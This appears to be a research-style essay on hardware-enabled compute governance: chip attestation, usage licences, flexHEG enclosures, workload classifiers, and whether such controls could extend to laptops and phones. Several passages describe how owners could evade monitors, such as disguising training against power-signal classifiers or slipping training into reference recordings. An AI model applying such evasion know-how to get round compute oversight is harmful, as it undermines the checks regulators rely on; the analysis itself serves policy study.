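# Extending hardware-enabled governance from AI accelerators to all computing devices

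## What controls built into AI chips do, and how they work

Hardware-enabled governance uses functions built into computer chips to report on, limit or stop what people do with those chips. Nearly everything written about it concerns AI accelerators, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI that companies buy in bulk for data centres. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of the most capable models typically use more than 100,000 H100s at once. A broader approach would put the same functions into every processor, including those in phones and household appliances. Whether that could work depends first on what the functions are and what they require from the rest of the device.

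Regulators look to chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can make another copy and send it abroad. Chips have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled, and very few firms can make advanced ones. O'Gara and colleagues point to Nvidia for design, TSMC for fabrication, and ASML among the suppliers of factory equipment. A government with influence over a handful of companies can therefore apply controls to most new accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs draw enough electricity for outsiders to notice, and that computation can be counted. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 of them.

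O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. They therefore expect rules for these chips to have little effect on anything besides AI. That argument does not apply to rules that also cover all other chips.

A control inside a chip can do four things. It can identify the chip, so that an inspector can tell one H100 from another and from a fake. It can report which firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) the chip has loaded, how many FLOP it has performed, and roughly where it is. It can limit the chip, for instance by slowing its links to other chips so that nobody can build a large cluster from such chips. And it can disable the chip, or slow it drastically, when some condition isn't met.

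Capability limits, disabling and reporting place very different demands on the hardware. A capability limit is a restriction fixed in the design, so it needs no contact with anyone once the chip leaves the factory. One version, which Ansari traces to a request for comment from the US export-control agency, would keep a chip's traffic with chips outside a pre-authorised group below 1 gigabyte per second. Disabling requires someone to keep renewing the chip's permission. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, an accelerator whose permission had lapsed would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Reporting restricts the owner less, but a report is useful only if its recipient has reason to believe it, and much of the engineering goes into providing that reason.

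### One exchange, step by step

Attestation is the standard way for a regulator to check that an accelerator is genuine and running the manufacturer's own firmware. The device provides a signed statement about its identity or the software it is running. An unsigned reply over the network is not enough, because whoever controls the server could make it return any answer they liked.

Digital signing uses two numbers that a computer generates as a pair, a private key that is kept secret and a public key that can be shared with anyone. A device that holds the private key can compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. Deriving the private key from the public key is impractical with present methods.

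1. At the factory, the manufacturer places a private key in the chip. Nvidia fuses its keys into the H100 during manufacture. The key, together with the small part of the chip that guards and uses it, is the root of trust: every later security check relies on it.
2. The manufacturer issues a certificate, a short file stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given model. It signs the certificate with a private key of its own.
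3. When the chip starts up, it measures its firmware. The measurement is a hash, a short number that a fixed formula computes from the whole of the code. Change one character of the code and the hash comes out completely different.
4. The verifier (whoever is checking: a regulator, a manufacturer, an online service) sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together, and sends back the result with its certificate.
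5. The verifier checks the certificate against the manufacturer's public key, the signature against the public key in the certificate, the random number against the one it sent, and the measurement against a list of approved firmware.

The chip returns h = H(firmware) and the signature s = Sign(k, h, n), where H is the hash formula, k is the chip's private key and n is the random number. The random number prevents replay, in which an owner could record a good answer, install altered firmware, and keep sending the recorded answer.

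Nvidia already runs this kind of exchange as a commercial service, Fleet Intelligence, for customers monitoring large numbers of accelerators. According to Nvidia, a small program on the server collects measurements from the accelerator, and certificates on the device tie them to Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia's attestation service then compares the measurements with reference values that the company generates when it builds the firmware. The customer gets a pass or fail result daily or on demand. Because the manufacturer is also the verifier, a regulator who relied on the result would be trusting Nvidia for both the certificate and the check.

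Passing the check shows only what the chip measured and that something holding a genuine chip's key answered just now. The verifier doesn't learn what the customer is computing, or for whom, unless the measured software also records that. A thief who extracts the private key can use their own computer to forge the chip's answers perfectly.

A usage licence is a signed permission that a chip needs in order to work, or to work at full speed. The chip supplies a random number, the licensing authority signs, and the chip checks the signature. Ansari summarises a circuit-level design by the researcher James Petrie in which the authority's public key is stored in permanent read-only memory and each checking circuit takes about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand copies spread across an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would occupy less than 1% of the chip. Each copy controls a piece of logic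 that the chip needs, so defeating one gains an attacker very little. Ansari suspects that each circuit would need more than 40,000 transistors once designers add the defences used in payment terminals and smartcards.

### The main published designs

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought operating licences to a wide policy audience. It proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, that the chip held a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If a check failed, the module would block the chip. This would prevent owners from running old firmware with a known vulnerability, and a smuggled chip would stop working once its licence lapsed.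 CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build this, and that the hard part would be making it resistant to tampering. It suggested starting with simple firmware licences on chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. Nvidia has been keen to distance itself from the idea of blocking chips. When it introduced its location-tracking software in December 2025, it said there was no "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

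The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is more ambitious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for agreements between rival states that have no inspector both would trust. The design puts the accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose chip, the guarantee processor, which can read the data and instructions passing between the accelerator and the outside world. The guarantee processor can then sign a claim such as "this model took less than a given number of FLOP to train" without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the private key and, optionally, blows microscopic fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. That circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that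 nobody can trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor can also enforce rules. Depending on the configuration, the chip's owner alone or a quorum of governments could change these rules, and a device that missed a regular update (every three months, say) would stop working.

The physical protection needed depends on the promise being made. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that a tamper-evident enclosure, which can't be opened without leaving a trace, is enough for checking claims about past use. A promise about future use also needs the self-destruct mechanism, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could otherwise cut out the guarantee processor. They also compare three ways of adding these functions to hardware. Building them into the accelerator gives the best security but takes longest. Changing all the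 leading designs would take one to four years, and it would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of a new generation until the old one is no longer useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Retrofitted parts would be quicker but easier to detach. Firmware updates would be quicker still, but no more secure than the protections already in the chip. All these estimates assume that buyers replace their hardware about as fast as they can.

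Ansari's April 2026 survey sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose (monitoring, verification, enforcement) and grades each on a four-step scale. Some appear under more than one grade because they have both an easy version and a hard one. The survey is a useful corrective to proposals that describe every mechanism as equally ready. The table below gives a selection and separates the mechanisms that need a governance function in the chip from those that do not.

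| Grade | Meaning | Outside the chip | In the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls | None |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries | Location from signal delay, attestation with existing commercial features |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, no working prototype | None | FLOP counting, flexHEG claims, off-switches, attestation that withstands a hostile state |
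| Speculative | Concept only | None | Built-in limits on links between chips, training runs that need several parties' signatures |

Everything in the top row works with ordinary chips. Controls that depend on the chip's own hardware are at least one grade lower, and those that could stop a determined owner are graded lower still.

The location entry is already somewhat out of date. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes a rudimentary working prototype on the H100, which times the chip's signed replies to servers at known places. Nvidia now presents its Fleet Intelligence tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips. On November 30, 2026, it said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators and that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (specialist firms that rent out AI computing)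 outside the United States. Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, a location-verification bill that was under consideration for the annual defence bill in November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

### What current accelerators already contain

Much of the groundwork is already in place on the H100. It has fused keys and can produce attestation reports, although Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Its secure boot goes beyond measuring firmware by refusing to run any that lacks the manufacturer's signature. It also has a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a protected area that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and from its owner. Counters on the chip track FLOP, memory accesses, power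 and traffic to other chips, but Ansari rates these as weak evidence against a hostile owner because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them.

Nvidia put the security features in its accelerators for commercial reasons, chiefly so that customers could rent part of someone else's machine without exposing their data. These features do not protect the accelerator's workings against a person with tools and physical access. For governance, that person is often the owner, which is why CNAS wanted existing technology hardened before anyone relied on it for export control. The flexHEG enclosure is an attempt to provide this missing physical protection.

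### What "all computing devices" covers

Taken literally, "all computing devices" covers servers, personal computers, phones, game consoles, cars, routers and microcontrollers, the small self-contained computers inside thermostats, toys and industrial sensors. Some of these already have roots of trust. CNAS cited the iPhone, which uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the device, and multiplayer games that use a security chip in the player's PC to prevent cheating.

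The governance designs were meant for only some computing devices. CNAS wanted its mechanisms primarily on data-centre chips, with limited ones on consumer graphics cards if export rules ever covered them. Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEG to govern only the most computation-heavy AI development, and assume that some computing power will always lie outside the scheme. Their example furthest from the data centre is a speculative passage on military drones, where they concede that it would be very difficult to stop someone from replacing the chip. Their design also assumes a sealed enclosure around each accelerator or group of accelerators, and firmware updates every few months, which a thermostat's microcontroller may have no network connection to receive.

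## Which devices would have to be covered, and why anyone would want it

Nobody who has published a detailed scheme for hardware-enabled governance wants it in every processor today. But several of these writers describe conditions in which covering AI accelerators would no longer be enough, and the other devices a regulator would need to cover depend on the condition. If people could train dangerous models with much less computation, the rules would have to cover gaming cards and powerful laptops. If the danger came from running an already trained model, the rules would have to cover any device with enough memory to hold it. A thermostat's microcontroller can neither train nor run such a model, so fears about AI give no direct reason to include it.

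### Why accelerators might not be enough

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the general argument for universal monitoring. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear weapon that anybody could build from simple materials. Out of billions of people, a few would want to use one, and punishing them afterwards would be too late to prevent the destruction. Governments would need the power to stop almost anyone, anywhere, before they acted, and Bostrom considers a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones. He also warns that a tyrant could use such a system, and leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball. Building controls into every computer would be a narrower form of this monitoring, limited to what people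 do with computers.

AI might become such a technology if training got cheap enough, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation. In a 2023 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, the host Rob Wiblin worried that a home computer might eventually do what then took an AI supercomputer. The episode's summary put that a decade or two away, and called tracking every dangerous collection of computers by then "both impractical and invasive". Wiblin and Heim, who was studying the control of computing power at the Centre for the Governance of AI, both thought governments would have to rely on having better AI than criminals. Heim did not conclude that every computer should carry controls.

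Aarne and Petrie (2025) take a similar view in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*. They argue that more efficient methods also help whoever has the most computing power, so the best models will keep coming from large data centres, whose owners can use them for defence. That works against threats a better model can block, but is little help against something like Bostrom's bomb, where attack is easy and defence nearly hopeless. People who disagree about universal controls often disagree about which kind of threat AI misuse will resemble.

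Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training one. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious users could still fine-tune models (train them a little further) and run them on uncontrolled consumer chips. They expect little harm from this, because such users would be unlikely to get a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But some developers publish their weights. The 2026 blog essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* predicted that open-weight models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. The US government had temporarily banned Fable over fears that people would use it for hacking and terrorism.

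The essay defends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended in July 2026. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030 but leave existing copies alone. Enforcing this would be much easier than checking what every home computer is running, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model that is already public by then.

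For universal controls to work, a government would also have to impose them years before it had evidence that it needed them. Aarne and Petrie concede that adding flexHEG to the most powerful consumer chips might seem appealing if small amounts of computing power turned out to be dangerous. By then, however, people would own huge numbers of uncontrolled chips that nobody could practically recall, so police and intelligence agencies would have to deal with the threat anyway.

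### Where the computing power is

The main argument against broad coverage is that it would add very little. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare to inspectors, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI computing power at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, counting Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

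The 99% figure depends heavily on what "AI-relevant" means. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), written for the same group's earlier scenario, counted only chips with at least about a quarter of an H100's performance and at least about a fifth of its performance per unit of chip area. A definition like that excludes phones and most laptops. The split is less extreme if all computing power is counted. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so five billion phones capable of 10^12 each would equal five million H100s, or roughly a third of Epoch AI's total for accelerators.

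That fraction is shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while the essay defending Plan A projects that the computing power of consumer hardware will not double until the mid-2030s. Computing power in a phone is also much less useful for training than the same amount in a data centre.

### How many ordinary devices one training run would take

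A simple formula gives the minimum number of devices:

N = C / (f × u × t)

Here C is the computation the training run needs, in FLOP, f is the speed of one device, in FLOP per second, u is the fraction of that speed the run gets, and t is the length of the run, in seconds. If a run needs 10^26 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and it gets 10% of the speed of devices that reach 10^13 FLOP per second, each device contributes 10^13 × 0.1 × 8.64 million, or 8.64 × 10^18 FLOP. The run therefore needs about 12 million devices.

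Frontier training runs have since exceeded that figure. Epoch AI estimated that a one-gigawatt site could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and described this as enough for a frontier-scale run at the end of 2025. A run of that size would need about 350 million of the same devices. The table repeats the calculation for other hardware. The speeds for consumer devices are round numbers, and the 40% for the H100 is Dean's assumption for well-run clusters.

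| Device | FLOP per second | Fraction used | Devices for 10^26 FLOP | Devices for 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest phone | 10^12 | 10% | 116 million | 3.5 billion |
| Good laptop | 10^13 | 10% | 12 million | 350 million |
| Strong gaming card | 10^14 | 10% | 1.2 million | 35 million |
| H100 in a data centre | 10^15 | 40% | 29,000 | 870,000 |

Plan A estimates that one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If there are around seven billion of them, 350 million is 5%, which roughly agrees with that estimate, although 10^13 is generous for an average phone. The essay defending the plan concludes that a government might just about be able to enlist that many machines, but not secretly. Attackers could also use malware to run computations on machines they don't own. Heim recalled malware that mined cryptocurrency on strangers' computers.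 The owners noticed that their machines had slowed down, so the attackers tried using only 20% of each processor.

A longer training run would need fewer devices, but Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Stretching the run from 100 days to nine months would cut the number of devices from 350 million to about 130 million. Epoch AI also reported that the computation used in frontier runs had recently been growing fivefold a year, so matching the frontier on ordinary devices gets harder every year. Reaching any fixed level of ability gets easier, however, so the case for covering laptops grows stronger for someone who worries about a fixed level and weaker for someone who worries about the frontier.

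### Why the true number is larger

The formula simply adds up computing power, but devices that train one model together have to keep exchanging results. In the simplest method, each device holds a full copy of the model, works on its own share of the data, and then sends its proposed changes to the others. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At one byte each they fill 671 gigabytes, and training needs more memory on top of that. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32, so neither can hold a full copy.

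Home connections are a worse obstacle. Data-centre networks can carry more than 400 gigabits per second, while connections for decentralised training carry less than 10, according to *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Epoch AI put typical home upload speeds at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, exchanging one set of updates for a model like DeepSeek v3 would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take about 5,000 years.

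Engineers have found ways around much of this. Devices can run hundreds of steps between exchanges and round off the numbers they send. One combination of such methods cuts the required bandwidth about a hundredfold, but this example would still take 50 years. Another approach solves the memory problem by splitting the model so that each device holds only a few of its layers. With this approach, the network also matters less as models grow, because computation increases faster than the amount of data that has to move.

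These methods reduce efficiency. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one to eight groups of machines that each trained a full copy had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Epoch AI extrapolates that trend to 10,000 copies and gets a sixfold drop in efficiency. Extrapolating to 350 million copies would give a drop of about 46-fold and raise the number of devices needed to 16 billion, more than the number of phones and computers in the world. Nobody has tested the trend anywhere near that far, and a real project would have many devices share each copy. Still, 350 million devices is clearly a minimum. Data centres have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips makes three-month runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP inefficient with present technology.

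### What decentralised training has achieved

People train models over the internet, and they are getting better at it quickly. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early run that volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days. A standard eight-accelerator server would have taken more than three months. Pluralis, a company that develops these methods, has since trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards around the world. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds the results of such training most promising for models of about that size.

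The largest decentralised training runs on Epoch AI's list, as of December 2025, used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what it estimates for xAI's Grok 4. According to the essay on Plan A, the largest successful run used specialised AI chips that happened to be in different places, so it is weak evidence about what phones could do. Epoch AI found that decentralised projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, and would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years if both kept growing at their current rates. It doubts that they will, because it expects decentralised projects to get access to only a fraction of the world's AI hardware. At its peak, Folding@home, a protein-simulation project and the largest volunteer computing effort so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is roughly the scale of GPT-4 but less than a hundredth of 3 × 10^27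 FLOP. Bitcoin's network shows that a decentralised project can grow much larger. Epoch AI values its infrastructure at about $30 billion, roughly enough to pay for an AI site capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run.

Epoch AI expects decentralised projects to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade, but perhaps not very far behind. It notes that rules that depend on training taking place in large data centres will not cover models small enough for decentralised training. Extending those rules to consumer graphics cards would cover the Pluralis run, but extending them to phones would cover almost no training done so far.

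### What the named proposals would cover

CNAS would put limited controls on consumer graphics cards only if export rules came to cover them. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt these cards altogether, though they describe Nvidia's best gaming cards as not dramatically weaker than its data-centre chips for AI and arguably better value. They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice any state or large company using such cards at scale. The supply is also probably too small to make stockpiling worthwhile, and a buyer who took a large share of it would be conspicuous. Authorities could also ask distributors to show that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers.

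Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, would go further. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, an online supplement to their book, they suggest making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They don't claim to know that nine would be dangerous, but they would rather prevent some people's interesting projects with a limit that is too low than risk everyone's lives with one that is too high. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. They also expect people to study existing models and find methods efficient enough to evade monitoring, so they want a ban on research as well.

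Plan A would not regulate phones and laptops unless production of consumer hardware seemed on track to reach about twice its present level. It would then cap production with tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that the chips could not train AI, or both. This provision is meant for an AI-driven economic boom that multiplies the number of devices until one group could gather enough of them unnoticed. Without such a boom, the condition for regulating them would not be met for about a decade.

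Extending hardware-enabled governance beyond AI accelerators looks politically difficult even for a small set of devices. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed international regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

### Where a legal line could fall

A rule that covers some ordinary devices has to define which ones. Performance is the obvious basis, and US export controls already use it. Aarne and Petrie judge that the October 2023 version of those controls captured the relevant chips well enough that buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling.

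It is hard to write a rule that spares consumers because top gaming cards are often within about a factor of three of data-centre chips on most measures of performance. Dean's cut-off of a quarter of an H100 would cover such cards. Raising it to half an H100 would exempt them, but would also exempt older data-centre chips such as Nvidia's A100, which Dean set the threshold to include. Memory separates gaming cards from data-centre chips better, but some laptops and workstations have more memory than an H100 and a small fraction of its speed. The rule would probably need to combine speed, memory and the speed of links to other chips.

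A fixed performance threshold also covers more ordinary devices as hardware improves. Dean estimates that AI chips' performance for their size grows 1.35-fold a year. If laptops improved at the same rate, the successors of one that manages 10^13 FLOP per second today would exceed a quarter of an H100's performance in about 11 years. A rule written for data centres would by then apply to ordinary computers, even if nobody had voted to extend it. Epoch AI finds the same problem with thresholds for models, which legislators have to keep raising unless they accept that a growing number of models will exceed them. Aarne and Petrie want countries to renegotiate chip thresholds continually, and would lower the permitted size of uncontrolled clusters if small ones proved dangerous.

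Yudkowsky and Soares suggest limiting how much computing power one owner may hold, which avoids banning any single product. Such a limit only makes sense for specialised chips. Eight H100s perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and so do 800 good laptops, so a medium-sized employer would exceed a limit set at that level if every processor counted.

Governments could also set different thresholds for different duties. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fairly low threshold for registering data-centre chips, because a registry is cheap and would make it easier to add stricter oversight later. Their reasoning applies poorly to consumer devices. They expect a census of data-centre chips to be fairly easy because a few companies own most of them and already keep records for export control. A census of laptops would have to reach hundreds of millions of households.

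## Proving what an ordinary processor is running

A performance threshold determines only which devices a rule covers. If the rule restricts how devices are used, such as a ban on training models above a certain size, the verifier also needs evidence of what each device has been doing. Signed evidence of this kind is called workload attestation. A firmware check is not enough, because a chip with approved firmware can train an AI model, run a weather model or sit idle.

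Researchers have developed workload attestation almost entirely for AI accelerators, where conditions are unusually favourable. Training a large model takes weeks or months and repeats the same kind of step many thousands of times. A few companies own most of the hardware and can admit inspectors.

### How it works on an accelerator

Most later work builds on a design proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). It uses a model's weights as a fingerprint of its training, since they depend on the data, the settings and the order of the steps.

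1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the part of the model held in the chip's memory. The timing has to be random, or the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy and stores it where the owner can't alter it. The owner keeps the copy itself.
3. The owner also keeps a transcript of the training run, which includes the data, the settings and checkpoints (the full weights at intervals).
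4. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes and asks for the transcript behind each one.
5. On computers that both sides trust, the inspector re-runs parts of the transcript and checks that they lead to the saved weights.

An inspector who accepts the transcript knows how much computation the run used and what data went into it. Shavit estimated how many chips inspectors would need to examine in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end, they would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

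Re-running a computation to check it is hard because computers round decimal numbers, and the result depends on the order in which a chip adds them. The same training run on two different chips therefore slowly drifts apart. One solution is to check only short stretches and tolerate small differences. If a fraction s of the stretches is fake and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of catching at least one fake is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. With a tenth of the stretches fake, 29 checks give a 95% chance. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combined such spot checks with a statistical test and wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs. Its largest models had 500,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as DeepSeek v3.

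The other solution is to make training exactly repeatable. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters while forcing every operation into a fixed order. Anyone can replay any step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary CPU and get a bit-for-bit identical result. This removes false alarms caused by rounding, but the training cost about five times as much as usual. Auditors can replay only selected steps, which costs about a tenth as much as a full audit in the cost model of *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on outsourced fine-tuning.

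A verifier can confirm a declared job by re-running it, but this doesn't reveal undeclared jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes adding compute accounting, in which the verifier estimates a data centre's total computation, for instance from its power use, and checks that the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a further check, in which a device at the data centre's edge hashes all incoming and outgoing traffic so that the verifier can later ask the owner to match it to declared work.

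Both checks are awkward when a data centre does something other than AI. Baker and colleagues suggest owners could move such work to CPUs and other chips not specialised for AI. A universal scheme would remove that option because it would cover those chips too.

### How well classifiers recognise training

A verifier can also try to infer the type of work from physical signals, without seeing any code or data. Training repeats a distinctive cycle. The chip runs data forward through the model, works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward step, and the chip's power use dips briefly during the update.

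Ansari cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres where nobody was trying to hide anything. Three papers from 2026 tested classifiers on disguised workloads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp) used a probe clamped around an accelerator's power cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson) used a similar probe but recorded only the permitted work, and flagged anything that looked different.

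| Study | Hardware | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia models, including a laptop card | 98.2% correct, with 3.06% false positives | 43–87% detected when the evader had studied the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% correct | 48–88% detected for the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected, by an operator who did not adapt to the monitor |

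These are good results for such a young field, and disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. Classification can also work on consumer hardware. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier made no errors on undisguised jobs on the laptop card, even when trained only on the other eight card models. But the non-AI jobs in their tests were mostly scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idling, a much narrower mix than a household PC runs.

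The owner's software could forge or replay the built-in readings, so Rahman and Tajdari want the chip to protect and sign those readings and to start only genuine monitoring software. A probe on the power cable doesn't depend on the owner's software, but someone has to install and guard it, which is feasible in a server hall but impractical for billions of phones.

### What changes on a PC or phone

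In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying AI treaties, three of which include re-running declared work. They argue that monitoring known chips still works when the rules extend to smaller amounts of computation, though it costs more, because inspectors monitor each chip separately. Their argument covers only AI accelerators, and they leave consumer graphics cards and CPUs to later research. Those devices lack nearly everything that makes accelerators easy to monitor.

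An ordinary device has no short list of declared jobs. Kimpson's accelerator was permitted only to read prompts, generate text and idle. When the reference recordings covered only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. A PC may run thousands of programs, and every new game or software update could be missing from the reference recordings. Recording each owner's normal use instead would let a dishonest owner include AI training in the recordings so that the monitor treated it as normal. In Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one type of training.

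Most programs on a PC also finish quickly and respond to keystrokes, network messages and the time of day. Replaying one exactly would require a record of all these inputs, including the owner's private messages and photos. A company can let inspectors re-run its work in a secure facility under supervision, but households probably wouldn't agree to that. Shavit rejected enforcing rules on personal computers as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

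Much of the code on a PC doesn't exist until it runs. A web browser, for example, receives programs from the sites its user visits and compiles them into machine code on the spot. That machine code can vary with the processor and the browser version, so a verifier can't keep a complete list of approved hashes for it.

The work also moves between processors within a device. A modern phone has a CPU, a graphics processor and an AI unit on one chip, and a program can use all three. Donaghy and colleagues showed that a CPU and a graphics processor can carry out exactly the same training step, so a monitor on one would miss training moved to the other. Measuring the whole phone's power use would cover both processors, but it would also include the screen and the radio.

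### Knowing which program was loaded

Ordinary computers can already keep a reliable list of the programs they load. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which proposes a way to catch cheating in online games, describes how Linux does it. Whenever the system loads a program or a shared library, it computes a hash of the file, adds it to a log, and updates a running total in the PC's security chip. If the owner later deletes an entry, the log no longer matches the total. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports no noticeable slowdown from this process, even in a stress test that hashed every file the computer ran.

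But the log records only what the computer loaded, and a verifier usually wants to know what the computer did. People write most AI training code in Python, which runs through an interpreter, a program that reads instructions from other files and carries them out. The interpreter's hash is the same whether those instructions train a model or rename photos. The verifier could also demand hashes of the instruction files, but would then have to judge millions of files that people write and change every day. No general method can determine everything a program will do from its code, so automated checks could not settle every case.

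The log is only as trustworthy as the operating system's core, which writes it. *PDRIMA* (2025) points out that all schemes built on the Linux method inherit this weakness. According to *PRA-TLS* (2026), Ruffin and colleagues found that unexpected system updates made uncompromised machines fail the check, and they found five ways for attackers to avoid it.

### Three rules a universal scheme could enforce

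A government could require every device to run only approved software, to refuse software on a prohibited list, or to count its operations and report totals above a threshold.

| Rule | What the chip must record | What the verifier learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only approved software | A signature check on each program | That everything loaded had approval | Misuse of approved programs, and code they interpret or compile |
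| Refuse listed software | Hashes or patterns of activity to compare with the list | Which listed programs the device tried to run | Anything new, altered or disguised |
| Count and report | Total operations, by type and period | Roughly how hard the device worked | The purpose of the work, and jobs spread over many devices |

The approved-software rule has by far the best record. Apple has applied it to the iPhone since 2008, and Shavit cites the App Store's signing system as a model for checking code on accelerators. Game consoles use a similar rule. Methods of breaking the iPhone's restrictions were common in the early to mid-2010s, but Baker and colleagues note that publicly known ones now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated them for years. So a manufacturer can control which programs load on more than a billion devices.

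Apple manages this partly by restricting what programs can do. With few exceptions besides browser engines, it doesn't let other companies' apps compile new machine code while they run. But Apple's signature only shows that it approved an app, not what people do with it. Some approved apps download open-weight models and run them on the phone. A regulator could tell Apple to reject those apps, but general-purpose tools such as browsers and programming apps would be harder to ban. PCs are a bigger problem, because programmers run unapproved code every time they test a change. An exemption for programmers would cover many of the people most able to train a model.

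The rule deals fairly well with work spread over many devices. If a million phones need the same app to join a training run, one mistaken approval lets the run go ahead, but the reviewer can also stop it on every phone by withdrawing that approval.

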